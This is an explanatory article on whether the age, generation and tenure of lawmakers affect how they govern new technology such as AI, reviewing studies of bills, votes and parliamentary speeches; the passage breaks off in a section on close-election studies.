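# Does the age of lawmakers and regulators affect how well they govern new technology?

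## What would it mean for a lawmaker's age to matter?

Members of national legislatures are usually older than the people they represent, and critics often blame that gap for slow or clumsy laws about technology. They argue that people who spent most of their lives without the internet cannot regulate social media, cryptocurrency or artificial intelligence (AI) well, and that younger lawmakers would do better. Political scientists have tested parts of this claim by comparing the bills that older and younger legislators introduce, and by examining the policies that follow when a younger candidate narrowly wins an election. Few of these studies measure age and technology policy together, so much of the evidence applies to the claim only by analogy.

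In the United States, the claim owes much of its popularity to a Senate hearing in April 2018, where senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive. Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican then aged 84, asked how Facebook could stay in business when its users paid nothing. Zuckerberg answered: "Senator, we run ads." Video of the exchange spread immediately as a symbol of a "doddering Congress", in the words of *How technology baffled an elderly Congress in 2018* (2019), a newspaper article that collects several such scenes from that year. Senator Roy Blunt, 68, asked such a confusing question about tracking devices that Zuckerberg said he was not sure of the answer. At a House hearing on cryptocurrency, Representative Collin Peterson, 74, began by saying "I don't know where to start" and then discussed President Roosevelt's decision to abolish the gold standard in 1933.

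Hatch's communications director, Matt Whitlock, disputed the popular reading of the clip. He wrote to The Washington Post that minutes earlier the senator had talked at length about Facebook's advertising, and that he had asked the question half rhetorically so that Zuckerberg would confirm the point. Whitlock added that Hatch had written more technology legislation than anyone. Whitlock's job gave him a reason to defend Hatch, but a twelve-second clip of one question shows very little about what the senator knew or what laws he had drafted.

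Critics of Congress have also complained about different things. Daniel Schuman, a former congressional staffer who worked for a technology lobbying group, talked about people coming from "different eras". Zach Graves, of a free-market technology group called the Lincoln Network, thought that members "weren't prepped properly", a complaint about staff work that would apply equally to a badly briefed member of 35. In Roll Call's *Congress' wide age gap comes into focus* (2026), Jon Ossoff, at 39 the youngest senator, called his chamber the "world's most powerful senior center". He objected that parenting is a distant memory for most senators and, separately, that many of them have been senators for decades. Voters may not care much about the distinction. In a July 2026 CNN poll, nearly six in ten adults called it a major problem that a quarter of the people in Congress were over 70, and only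 8 percent saw no problem.

Kevin Munger, a political scientist who studies gerontocracy (rule by the old), puts the worry more carefully in a Penn State *Q&A*. He grants that older legislators bring decades of knowledge, and that it is good to have experienced people in charge of international relations. But digital technology is reshaping the economy, society and defence, and he argues that accumulated wisdom in these areas "may be out of date".

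### How old legislatures are

Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress* (2025) puts the median age in January 2025 at 57.5 years in the US House of Representatives and 64.7 in the Senate. Both medians were lower than in the previous Congress, two years earlier, when they were 57.9 and 65.3. Before this drop, the Senate median had risen for three Congresses in a row.

Averages make comparison with other countries easier, because the sources for those countries report averages. The figures for Congress below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress*, and the figure for American adults comes from USAFacts' *Is Congress representative of the American people?*, which draws on Census Bureau estimates. The source for Germany is *Durchschnittsalter* ("average age"), a table in the Bundestag's data handbook (2025). The source for Britain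 is *What do we know about the 2024 cohort of MPs?* by Cracknell, a statistician at the House of Commons Library, and the source for Japan is *Japan Lower House Election Winners Aged 54.7 on Average*, a report by the news agency Jiji Press.

| Group | When | Average age |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate | January 2025 | 63.9 |
| US House of Representatives | January 2025 | 57.9 |
| Japan, House of Representatives | February 2026 election | 54.7 |
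| UK House of Commons | 2024 election | 48 |
| German Bundestag | start of the 2025 term | 47.2 |
| US adults (18 and over) | 2025 | 48.5 |

The average member of the House is about nine years older than the average American adult, and the average senator about fifteen. Part of the gap exists because the Constitution bars anyone under 25 from the House and anyone under 30 from the Senate. The average also depends on when it is measured. As Cracknell notes, members age along with their parliament, so the British average will return to about 50 within a couple of years of the election. The average age in the Bundestag has varied little over its history, from a low of 46.6 in 1972 to a high of 52.3 in 1961.

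Members' ages also vary widely around the average. In August 2026, according to Roll Call, the oldest member of Congress was Senator Charles Grassley, 92, who had entered the House at 41 after the 1974 election. The youngest, Representative Maxwell Frost, was born in 1997. Turnover is now unusually high. The 120th Congress, which convenes in January 2027, will have at least 109 new House members, more than in any election cycle since at least 1998, according to *How "wave babies" took over Congress* (Radcliffe and Marriner, 2026). *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction* (Green and Hunter, 2026) reports that the Senate is expected to have its largest group of newcomers since 1946. Four prominent members who entered Congress between 1981 and 1987 are leaving, including Nancy Pelosi and Mitch McConnell.

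All this will probably lower the medians, since newcomers tend to be younger. In January 2025, 48 of the 61 first-time House members were below the chamber's median age. But not all newcomers are young. *How one freshman photo defines the new Congress* (McFall, 2026) describes a picture of five incoming House members, including Melat Kiros, a 29-year-old first-time candidate, and Paul LePage, a 78-year-old former governor of Maine.

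### Age, cohort, period and tenure

An age effect is a difference in behaviour that comes from how old a person is at the time. For example, a lawmaker might ignore a reform at 75 because its benefits are twenty years away, but would have fought for it at 45. The next lawmaker to reach 75 should show the same effect.

A cohort effect comes from when a person was born and what their generation lived through, and it lasts for life. Researchers often sort people into named generations. Ballotpedia's *Ages of members of the 119th Congress* gives the usual boundaries: the Silent Generation (born 1928 to 1945), Baby Boomers (1946 to 1964), Generation X (1965 to 1980), Millennials (1981 to 1996) and Generation Z (1997 to 2012). These labels can be confusing because, at any given moment, "Boomer" refers to both a birth cohort and a stage of life.

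A period effect changes people of all ages at the same time. For example, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AI became an active political issue for 30-year-old and 80-year-old lawmakers alike.

A tenure effect comes from the number of years a person has served in a legislature or agency. Seniority is the rank and power that come with tenure, such as the chair of a committee. Tenure and age often rise together, as they have for Grassley, but people of very different ages can have the same tenure. Kiros and LePage, who are 49 years apart in age, will both start with no service in Congress. New members may still have experience from other offices, as LePage does from his years as a governor. By Radcliffe and Marriner's count, 57 percent of the new House Democrats and 13 of the 32 new House Republicans have held elected office before.

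Suppose Hatch really did not know how Facebook made money when he asked his question. If the cause was his age, senators who are 40 today will have the same trouble with new technology at 84. If it was his cohort, they will not, at least with social media, and the problem will shrink as older generations leave. If it was the period, colleagues of every age would have struggled in 2018 and would do better now. If decades in the Senate had cut him off from ordinary life, as Ossoff suspects of his colleagues, an 84-year-old newcomer would have done better. The case for a remedy such as an age limit depends heavily on which of these is true.

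### Why one snapshot cannot separate them

A study that observes people in a single year cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of birth year, because people of the same age were born at the same time. Everyone who turns 76 in 2026, for example, was born in 1950. A study of one Congress may find that older members introduce fewer technology bills, but that result would fit an age effect (they are older now) and a cohort effect (they were born earlier) equally well.

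Adding a second year helps less than one might expect. In a hypothetical example, one legislator was born in 1950 and newly elected in 2018, and the other was born in 1970 and has been in office since 1998. The technology bill counts are invented.

| Legislator | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1950, in office since 2018 | age 68, 0 years served, 1 bill | age 76, 8 years served, 3 bills |
| Born 1970, in office since 1998 | age 48, 20 years served, 3 bills | age 56, 28 years served, 5 bills |

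The younger legislator introduces two more bills than the older one in both 2018 and 2026, and each introduces two more in 2026 than in 2018. At least three explanations fit all four bill counts.

On a cohort explanation, each later year of birth adds 0.1 bills, so a 20-year difference in birth year produces the gap of two bills. On this explanation, the rise occurred because technology became a bigger subject between 2018 and 2026, which added two bills for everyone.

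If age explains the gap, birth year is irrelevant and each additional year of age lowers a legislator's total by 0.1 bills. A twenty-year age difference then produces the same gap of two bills. Both legislators also aged eight years, which should have lowered their totals by 0.8 bills each, so other changes over those years must have added 2.8 bills to each total.

If tenure is the explanation, neither age nor birth year matters, and each year of service adds 0.1 bills. The legislator born in 1970 has served twenty years longer, which again gives a difference of two bills. Over eight more years, each legislator gains 0.8 bills from added service and the remaining 1.2 from wider changes over that period.

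A researcher can test the tenure explanation by finding a legislator born in 1970 who also arrived in 2018. That legislator should introduce three bills that year if age or cohort explains the difference, but only one if tenure does. No legislator can provide a similar test between age and cohort. For example, someone born in 1958 is 68 in 2026, the age at which the older legislator was first observed. The cohort explanation predicts 3.8 bills for this person (1, plus 0.8 for being born eight years later, plus 2 for the times), and the age explanation also predicts 3.8 (1, plus 2.8 for the times).

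This result holds for any choice of numbers. If the number of bills is a × age + c × birth year + p × current year, plus a constant, then adding any amount to both a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every prediction unchanged, because age + birth year − current year is always zero. Data on age, birth year and current year alone therefore cannot determine the three slopes.

Pew Research Center describes age-period-cohort analysis as a statistical tool for determining the effects of generation. Any such tool needs an assumption that doesn't come from the data, for example that everyone within a generation shares the same cohort effect, or that the period had no effect on the behaviour being studied. Its results are only as good as that assumption. However, the assumption is needed only to separate straight-line trends. If lawmakers of every age suddenly begin to introduce AI bills in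 one year, gradual effects of ageing or birth year can't explain the jump.

Comparing generations at the same age rules out age as the explanation for differences between them. Timm (2026) does this for the Senate in a data blog post, *Gen X and the Senate's Delayed Handoff*, using membership records from 1913 to 2025. Boomers held 61 of the 100 seats in 2025, while earlier generations had held between 40 and 48 at the same age. Cohort and period can both explain that difference, since Boomers are a very large generation and Americans live much longer than they did a century ago. Timm attributes the Boomers' hold on the chamber more to the number who entered late than to unusually long Senate careers, so a chamber can be old even if its members haven't served especially long.

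Comparing lawmakers by tenure can also mislead, because elections filter who stays. In Radcliffe and Marriner's data, 60 percent of House newcomers go on to win four elections in a row, compared with 50 percent of newcomers who had never held elected office. Veterans may therefore differ from newcomers because service changed them, or because the people who last were different from the start.

### What counts as responding to a technology

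Even if a researcher could isolate the effect of age, they would still have to say what age is supposed to affect. Responsiveness to a new technology means how soon and how competently officials go through the stages of noticing it, acting on it and revising what they did.

Lawmakers first have to pay attention to a technology by holding hearings, asking questions and hiring staff who know the subject. Then someone introduces a bill, which any member of Congress can do alone. To pass, the bill needs majorities in both chambers and, in practice, the cooperation of the committee chairs and party leaders who control what comes to a vote. Once it becomes law, legislators oversee how agencies and companies carry it out. Later they have to revise it, because the technology has changed or parts of the law never worked.

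A member's age could plausibly affect what they pay attention to and which bills they introduce, since members do both largely on their own. Whether a bill passes may depend more on the ages of a few chairs and leaders than on the average age of the chamber. A legislator can also do well at one stage and badly at another. If Whitlock was right, Hatch was among the members of Congress who wrote the most technology bills in the same year that he became notorious for not understanding technology.

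Speed and competence also don't always go together. A legislature might pass a social media law within months of a scandal, but with a definition so loose that it covers e-mail and misses the next popular app. That would be fast but bad lawmaking, and if the legislature never returned to the definition, it would have failed at revision too. Another legislature might hold early hearings, listen to engineers, conclude that existing fraud and privacy law covers the problem, and pass nothing. It would score zero on a count of statutes, even though it noticed the technology promptly and thought about it properly.

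A finding that younger lawmakers want tighter or looser rules for AI would not by itself show that they govern it better. Lawmakers who understand a technology may regulate it heavily or lightly, but heavy regulation can also come from panic, and light regulation from neglect.

A lawmaker's age may also matter because it affects whom they respond to. Political scientists distinguish descriptive representation, in which officials share the traits of the people they represent, from substantive representation, in which they act for those people's interests. Young people are descriptively underrepresented worldwide. In *Youth participation in national parliaments*, a report for the Inter-Parliamentary Union (an international organisation of parliaments), Joshi (2026) found that 2.8 percent of the world's parliamentarians are aged 30 or under, and 19.0 percent are 40 or under. Almost half of the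 world's population is under 30.

Joshi argues that younger members would also pay more attention to issues such as housing, climate, privacy and disinformation. Part of the support comes from interviews with 64 current and former young members of parliament, who are describing themselves. One of them, the former British MP Danielle Rowley, said that young members bring "an understanding of emerging technology" and work best alongside the experience of older ones. The political scientist James Curry made a parallel claim about older members of Congress, telling Roll Call that they spend more time on lesser-known issues affecting the elderly, regardless of who lives in their district. This reasoning is harder to apply to technology. Older people have an obvious interest in pensions, but there is no obvious "young" position on how strictly to regulate an AI company, so we cannot infer from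 the shortage of young members which policy they would have pursued.

### Ways in which age could work

Age could matter through familiarity with technology, which is the subject of most jokes about older lawmakers. People who use a technology, as some lawmakers now use AI in their work, may see sooner what it does and where it fails. Familiarity varies by cohort, but anyone can acquire it at any age.

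Time horizon is closer to a pure age effect, since an 80-year-old official can expect to live with the consequences of a decision for fewer years than a 40-year-old. Career incentives overlap with time horizon. A member who expects thirty more years in politics may want to become known for a new subject before rivals do, while one about to retire has less to fear from voters and donors. But these incentives follow age only loosely, since a member can retire at 50, and Chuck Grassley was still in the Senate at 92.

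Psychologists study how memory, mental speed and openness to new ideas change over a lifetime, and how much people of the same age differ. Any such change would also be an age effect, and could affect every stage of governing a technology, from first paying attention to it to revising the rules.

Knowledge and power come mainly from tenure rather than age. Long service teaches members how to get a bill through and how to question an agency. It also brings what Curry calls "clout," in the form of committee chairs, leadership posts, or a move from the House to the Senate. Veterans who understand a technology can use that power to push a law through, but it also allows those who don't to keep a law from a vote.

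## Do older and younger legislators introduce and support different bills?

Legislators mostly choose which bills they introduce, so those bills are good evidence of what interests them. Two teams of political scientists have compared the bills introduced by legislators of different ages or generations, one in the US House of Representatives and the other in 31 state legislatures. Neither team looked at technology. Researchers who study AI in legislatures have collected thousands of votes and speeches, but they mostly compare parties, so their results show little about age.

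### Older members and less prominent issues

In *Lawmaker Age, Issue Salience, and Descriptive Representation in Congress*, Curry and Haydon (2015) asked whether older members of the House pay more attention to problems that mainly affect older Americans. They examined all 13,600 bills that voting members introduced from 2005 to 2008, two years under a Republican majority followed by two under a Democratic one. An academic database had already sorted each bill into one of 220 topics. Curry and Haydon counted every bill in three topics, including housing for the elderly, as a "senior bill". For twenty broader topics, they each read the bills' titles and summaries separately, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They excluded bills that used Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, only as leverage, such as one that would have cut off Medicare money from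 hospitals that did not publish their prices. This left 463 senior bills, about 3% of the total.

They expected a member's age to matter more on less salient issues, meaning those that get less public attention. When a prominent programme such as Medicare is at stake, older voters organise, and groups such as the AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, press members of every age. Even a 40-year-old whose district is full of retirees then has good reason to introduce a Medicare bill. Few voters follow the rules on elder abuse, so a member is likely to take up that subject only out of personal interest, which older members may be more likely to have.

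To measure salience, Curry and Haydon counted New York Times articles in each broad policy area and split the bills at the median. They then estimated how the sponsor's age and the share of district residents over 65 changed the odds that a bill was a senior bill. In the table, a positive number means higher odds, and the number in brackets is the standard error, which measures uncertainty. By convention, researchers rely on an estimate only if it is at least about twice as large as its standard error.

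| Bills | Number of bills | Each extra year of the sponsor's age | Each extra percentage point of residents over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13,600 | 0.001 (0.008) | 0.041 (0.025) |
| High salience | 7,025 | −0.010 (0.009) | 0.052 (0.026) |
| Low salience | 6,575 | 0.029 (0.014) | −0.026 (0.046) |

Across all bills, the sponsor's age made almost no difference. For high-salience bills, the share of older constituents mattered, but the sponsor's age did not. Members from districts where about 21 percent of residents were over 65 were almost twice as likely to introduce a senior bill as those from districts where about 11 percent were. For low-salience bills, only the sponsor's age clearly mattered.

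Curry and Haydon report that a 62-year-old member was 67 percent more likely than a 48-year-old to introduce a low-salience senior bill. The coefficient in the table implies a smaller gap. Each year of age multiplies the odds by e^0.029, or about 1.03, which comes to about 1.5 over fourteen years. The standard error is consistent with anything from a 2 percent increase to more than a doubling over the same age gap. Senior bills made up only about 2 percent of the low-salience group, so even the 67 percent figure means a change from roughly 1.5 bills in a hundred to 2.5.

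The low-salience group is also odd. Of its 131 senior bills, 119 belong to a single topic, elderly issues and assistance, which includes the administration of Social Security, the public pension system. Social Security is a prominent issue, and Curry and Haydon themselves recall that Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, called it the "third rail of politics". It is in the low-salience group because they measured newspaper coverage for 20 broad policy areas, and social welfare as a whole received less than health care did. Their explanation fits elder abuse well, but it is harder to believe that voters were not paying attention to Social Security.

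Their 2015 model also doesn't account for how many years the sponsor had served, so part of the effect could come from tenure. It does account for whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party, ideology, seats on three committees and which Congress the bill came from. Four years of data are also too few to tell whether members turned to these issues as they aged or belonged to a generation that always cared about them.

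Haydon and Curry summarised the 2018 journal version of their study in *Congress is old. Does it matter?* For that version, they replaced their separate measures of older constituents with one index, which combined the share of residents over 65 with the Social Security benefits paid in the district, and they found the same pattern. As an example, they give Orrin Hatch, the senator in the "we run ads" exchange, who in his eighties became a leading supporter of research on medical marijuana while remaining fairly conservative about other drugs. They suggest that his age explains this combination, but that is a guess about one senator, and their data cover only the House.

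They also suggest that an old Congress may give less attention to issues that matter to the young because it focuses on older people, but they did not test this. A member can introduce bills on both nursing homes and AI, and nothing in their data shows that older members neglected technology.

Their argument about salience may still apply to technology by analogy. If it does, a member's background should matter most while a technology is obscure, and less once voters and parties begin to take sides. Lawmakers' ages would then have made more difference to AI bills before the release of ChatGPT than they do now.

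### Millennials in state legislatures

*In the Interest of Millennials?* (Rouse, Hunt and Barth, 2024) examines generation instead of age, testing whether Millennial state legislators sponsor more bills on the issues that matter most to their generation. State legislatures suit this question because their members are younger than those of Congress. The data cover 4,233 legislators, about 12 percent of them Millennials, in 31 states, and more than 22,000 bills from 2017 and 2018.

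Rouse and colleagues counted something as a Millennial issue if it affected Millennials more than older people in some concrete way and Millennials called it a priority more often than others did. They measured priorities with a November 2020 survey that asked 1,247 people how important each of eleven issues was to their own age group or generation. The four issues that met both criteria were student loans and college costs, climate change and energy, guns, and the legalisation of marijuana. Job availability also ranked higher among Millennials, but the researchers left it out because worries about jobs are not special to one generation and the category was too broad to match with bills.

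They then looked for bills on the four issues, using the categories of a national database, searches for terms such as "student loan", and reading by hand. They discarded bills that went against the position most Millennials hold, such as one that would have weakened gun safety rules in schools. About 10 percent of all the bills qualified. The survey came two or three years after the legislators introduced these bills, and by then politicians may have helped shape which issues Millennials called priorities.

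Rouse and colleagues counted each legislator's qualifying bills and compared Millennials with everyone else, controlling for party, sex, race, the total number of bills the legislator sponsored, and the district's education level and 2016 presidential vote. They also controlled for seniority in the chamber, which Curry and Haydon's 2015 model leaves out. Seniority matters because Millennial legislators are usually newcomers, and newcomers introduce fewer bills.

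Millennials sponsored slightly more of these bills than their colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. The raw counts differed much more by party, with the average Democrat sponsoring 0.84 qualifying bills over the two years and the average Republican 0.29. The researchers also tested whether being a Millennial made more difference in one party than in the other. That result also fell just short of significance, and they could be confident that the Millennial effect was above zero only among Republicans.

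The most striking example is gun control, where Millennials made up nearly 20 percent of the Republicans who sponsored bills, although they sponsored only 8 percent of all Republican bills. Democratic sponsors of gun-control bills were less likely than average to be Millennials. But few Republicans introduce gun-control bills, so a handful of legislators could account for much of the Republican gap. When the researchers analysed the four issues separately, the estimated differences between Millennials and others were again not significant.

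The paper describes its results as suggestive, which seems right. The abstract gives too strong an impression when it states that Millennial legislators are more likely to sponsor these bills.

Rouse and colleagues also did not try to separate the effects of generation and age. A 30-year-old legislator in 2017 might care about student debt because tuition was high when Millennials went to college, or because people that age are still paying off their loans. They acknowledge that only data following the same legislators as they age could settle this, and that Millennials are not yet old enough for such a study.

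The share of Millennials in a legislator's district had no effect either, although Curry and Haydon found that the share of older residents did matter for prominent issues. The Millennial share probably had no effect because it varies little between districts. In the middle half of districts, it ranged from 19 to 25 percent. A young legislator therefore represents young people in general more than an unusually young district.

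None of the eleven survey issues concerned technology, so the study's results apply to AI or social media bills only by analogy. They do not support the claim that younger members would legislate very differently. Generation made a small and uncertain difference even on issues the researchers chose because Millennials care about them.

### How state legislators voted on AI

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) used a database kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures to identify 181 AI bills that state legislators proposed between 2018 and 2022, of which 27 became law. They also found 32 recorded votes on final passage between 2019 and 2022, in which legislators cast more than 1,700 individual votes.

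Two people read each bill and sorted it into one of two types. Consumer-protection bills guard the public against misuse of AI. For example, a 2022 Colorado bill required state agencies to tell the public when and how they use facial recognition. The remaining bills mostly promote economic growth, such as one Utah adopted in 2020 that set up AI partnerships between its universities and private companies.

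To explain each vote, the researchers used the legislator's party, ideology, chamber and membership on a committee responsible for the bill, along with state conditions such as income and unemployment. The characteristics they describe do not include age, generation or years of service, so their results cannot show whether older legislators voted differently from younger ones.

Party and ideology did predict votes on the consumer protection bills, but neither made a consistent difference on the economic bills. Democrats had a 99.8 percent probability of voting yes on consumer protection, compared with 84 percent for Republicans. Conservative legislators were also less likely than liberal ones to vote yes on these bills, and members of the responsible committee were more likely than other legislators to do so.

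Age could explain some of the party gap. Rouse and colleagues found that Millennial state legislators are more likely than their colleagues to be Democrats. If younger legislators of both parties favoured consumer protection more than older ones did, part of Democrats' greater support would come from having more young members. Likewise, a comparison of young and old legislators that ignored party would count some of the difference between Democrats and Republicans as an age difference. A study would need to include both party and age in the same model to separate their effects.

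States were also less likely to adopt AI laws, and legislators were less likely to propose them, when unemployment and inflation were high. In *Making AI policy* (2025), a podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Parinandi suggested that lawmakers fear blame for supporting a technology that voters think destroys jobs. Inflation is an example of a period effect, since Parinandi and colleagues used a single national rate each year for legislators of every age. But in some of the models, once a bill came to a vote, legislators were more likely to support it in bad economic times. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators may see AI bills as useful for the economy and still put off passing them until conditions improve.

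### Why roll-call votes are a weak test

Adding every legislator's birth date to these 1,700 votes would reveal little, because the votes hardly differ. If 99.8 percent of Democrats vote yes, older Democrats as a group would look almost identical to younger ones even if every no vote came from a legislator over 70. An age difference would be easier to find among Republicans, who voted no on consumer protection about one time in six.

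Votes are so one-sided partly because leaders control the agenda and rarely schedule a final vote they expect to lose. The 181 bills in the database produced only 32 final votes, so at least 149 bills had no recorded final vote that the researchers could use. If younger members sponsored many of those bills and older chairs blocked them, roll calls would not show it.

Party discipline also hides personal differences. A legislator with doubts about a bill may still vote with the party to avoid a fight with its leaders, or because adopting the party's position is easier than working one out on a technical subject. Rouse and colleagues studied sponsorship because legislators face less party pressure over the bills they introduce. In a roll call, members can also only vote yes or no on a text that somebody else wrote, so a member who finds a definition of AI badly drafted may vote yes along with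 a colleague who has not read it.

AI seems to have become a more partisan subject over the same years. Parinandi and colleagues calculated how far apart the parties voted on each roll call and found that this measure grew faster for AI than for other subjects. However, the formula in their footnote, as written, gives a score of zero when every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no, which is the most partisan vote possible. If they used that formula, the trend is unreliable.

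According to *How New Issues Become Polarized*, AI policymaking from 2017 to 2022 gave the two parties openings to work together. A NOTUS reporter concludes in *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* that views in Congress now largely follow party lines. Democrats mostly want more guardrails, while most Republicans prefer a hands-off approach.

The effect of age is hard to detect in votes from either period. In the early years, most legislators voted for any AI bill that reached the floor. They now disagree more, but mainly along party lines.

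### Who introduces AI bills in Congress

Bill introductions avoid some of these problems. Heonuk Ha, a researcher at the University of Michigan, described his study of them in the same Niskanen Center podcast. He collected 204 AI bills that members of Congress introduced from 2021 to 2024, 113 in the House and 91 in the Senate. Democrats sponsored roughly 70 percent of them. He found few AI bills from before 2021, and he thinks the release of ChatGPT contributed to the later surge.

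Ha had a computer sort short summaries of the bills into groups according to the words they shared, a method known as topic modelling. He settled on five groups:

- technology and innovation
- government operations and the regulation of AI-generated content
- research and education
- data and digital governance
- healthcare and human services

He then scored each summary with a dictionary of positive and negative words to judge whether the bill presented AI mainly as an opportunity or a risk. Democrats' bills were more positive overall and leaned towards public welfare, such as education, while Republicans' bills gave more weight to security and defence. Ha acknowledged that summaries of 50 to 100 words leave out details that may matter, that counting words can miss the context, and that he had to decide what each of the computer's groups meant.

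In the interview, Ha compared years, parties and chambers, but not sponsors of different ages or lengths of service. He found that House bills presented AI more positively than Senate bills, which were more cautious. Ha attributes this difference to senators' longer terms, broader constituencies and tendency to deliberate more slowly. Age could also contribute, since senators are on average several years older than representatives. Comparing the two chambers cannot separate these explanations, because the chambers differ in all these ways at once.

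The Senate is the older chamber, but it introduced more AI bills per member than the House. With 100 senators and 435 voting representatives, Ha's figures amount to about 0.91 AI bills per senator and 0.26 per representative. If old age strongly discouraged lawmakers from taking up AI, the Senate would probably lag behind. But senators may introduce more bills of every kind, so the comparison is weak evidence that age doesn't matter.

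A more recent list, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), allows a similar comparison. As of its last update on August 3, its section on restrictions for companies that develop and deploy AI contained 37 proposals, nine of which had versions in both chambers. Only one, a package of online safety rules for children called the KIDS Act, had passed either chamber. Steptoe names 22 senators and 26 representatives as sponsors, more than a fifth of the Senate and about 6 percent of the House.

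Steptoe's list does not give sponsors' ages, so it cannot show whether they are younger than their colleagues. Checking this would require finding each sponsor's date of birth in an official biography and comparing their ages with the median for each chamber. But Pew's medians date from January 2025, and members who stayed were more than a year and a half older when Steptoe updated its list.

Even then, it would be a simple count with no controls. Sponsors might be younger than average because they belong to a particular party, or older because they sit on a powerful committee. Steptoe also selects the bills it considers important, so the list is not a complete or random sample. The answer could also depend on whether one counts bills or people. Senators Josh Hawley and Adam Schiff are each named on three of the proposals, so a count of bills would include each of their ages three times and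 a count of people only once.

A lawmaker can take the lead on AI at almost any age. Bernie Sanders, born in 1941, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, born in 1989, lead the Senate and House versions of a bill that would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that includes federal safety reviews of AI products. Chuck Grassley, the oldest member of Congress, leads the Senate version of another bill on Steptoe's list, which would protect whistleblowers who report security problems with AI. These lawmakers may be exceptions, though, and leading a bill doesn't show how much of it they wrote or how well they understand the technology.

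About ten of the 37 proposals mainly protect children and teenagers, for example by requiring chatbots to check users' ages. One, the Senior Chatbot Protection Act, concerns older adults. If Curry and Haydon are right that older lawmakers are drawn to the lesser-known problems of old age, older lawmakers should be more likely than younger ones to sponsor bills like this. One bill is too few to test that, but a test may become possible as more appear.

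### What members of parliament say about AI

Speeches give researchers far more material than votes or bills, and members can speak on a subject without anyone passing a law. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The study covers how politicians talk about AI and work, not every kind of AI regulation.

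They searched the speeches in many languages for terms related to AI and automation and found 19,411 candidates. A language model identified 5,317 of these that dealt with AI and work. It also recorded whether each speech described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted the government to do. On a main test set of 538 speeches, the model and a human coder agreed on relevance 97.8 percent of the time. The model did not receive the speaker's party family or the hypotheses, which reduced the risk that it would reproduce stereotypes about the parties.

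Speeches that mentioned AI or related technologies rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. Over the same period, the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. A period effect would produce this kind of change, but the analysis did not compare how quickly members of different ages took up the subject.

Parties raised AI and work at similar rates but differed greatly in what they said about it. Among speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left described AI as a threat to workers, while 80 to 86 percent of those from liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties described it as an opportunity. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often. A speech could mention both, so a party's figures can total more than 100 percent.

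Most of the remedies speakers proposed would help AI spread. Investment and support for adoption made up 55.2 percent of the proposals, regulation and restrictions 21.8 percent, training 20.6 percent, and compensation for workers who lose out 2.3 percent. Members of governing parties were more likely than opposition members to see AI as an opportunity and to favour investment, even in comparisons between parties of the same family and country.

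This study cannot test for an effect of age, generation or tenure because the researchers combined all the speeches that members of one party in one country gave in a year, then calculated measures such as the share that mentioned a threat. A speech by a 28-year-old member of Germany's Left party in 2025 therefore counts the same as one by a 75-year-old colleague.

This also leaves open how much of the difference between parties comes from ideology alone. If radical-left members were much younger than conservative ones, age could explain some of the gap between their parties, and the combined figures would not show it. Still, party differences this large suggest that replacing older members with younger ones from the same parties would change the debate less than an election that shifted seats between parties.

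A researcher could test this with the same speeches. The collection records who gave each one, and Chueri and Törnberg plan to make their data public. After adding each speaker's year of birth and first year in parliament, the researcher could compare older and younger members of the same party, and newcomers with veterans of the same age. The period from 2023 to 2026 is too short to separate the effects of age from those of generation, but the data would show whether politicians of different ages talk about AI differently.

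## Does electing a younger politician change policy?

Bills, votes and speeches cannot show what would have happened if a younger person had held the same office. Places that elect young politicians usually differ from places that do not. In Japan, for example, *Does the Underrepresentation of Young People in Political Institutions Matter for Social Spending?* (McClean, 2023) found that municipalities with mayors under 50 tend to be larger, to be closer to a big city and to have younger populations. If these places spend more on nurseries, the reason may be their many young parents rather than their mayor's age.

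Researchers can get around this problem by studying elections that could have gone either way. They have done so for mayors in Italy, Japan and the Brazilian Amazon, and for town councils in Bavaria. Technology regulation is not a main outcome in any of these studies.

### How a close election works as an experiment

Suppose a 30-year-old runs for mayor against a 60-year-old in each of two similar towns, Eastfield and Westfield, and 10,000 people vote in each town. The 30-year-old wins by 5,020 votes to 4,980 in Eastfield and loses by the same margin in Westfield. In either town, the other candidate would have won if 21 of the winner's voters had switched, and rain or an embarrassing news story on polling day might have been enough to change the result. Voters in the two towns seem about equally willing to have a young mayor, and which town got one was mostly a matter of chance.

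Suppose that two years later Eastfield spends €130 per child on day care and Westfield spends €100. This pair alone can't show that electing the younger candidate caused the gap, because Westfield may have lost its largest employer in the meantime. Across hundreds of such towns, differences like this should roughly cancel out, and any gap that remains is the effect of electing the younger candidate.

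Near ties are rare, so researchers also use somewhat less close races. They order the towns by the younger candidate's margin, then fit one line through the towns where that candidate lost and another through the towns where that candidate won. The estimated effect is the gap between the two lines at an exact tie. This method, called regression discontinuity, usually gives more weight to races closer to a tie.

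The method assumes that towns where the younger candidate narrowly won were similar before the election to towns where they narrowly lost. Researchers can partly check this assumption. McClean compared the two groups' population, age structure and welfare spending and found them similar. He also found no sign that younger candidates had won suspiciously many of the narrowest races, which might have meant that someone was manipulating the count.

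*Old and Young Politicians* (Alesina, Cassidy and Troiano, 2019) compared Italian mayors who had won by two percentage points or less. Chance decides which candidate takes office in a race that close, but the younger candidate may differ from the older one in more than age. For example, a 30-year-old who nearly ties with an experienced rival may have made up for a thin record with a better education.

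| Mayors who won by two points or less | Younger candidate won | Older candidate won |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 43.4 | 55.3 |
| University degree | 56% | 43% |
| Years in elected city office | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Women | 15% | 11% |
| Born in the town they govern | 39% | 52% |

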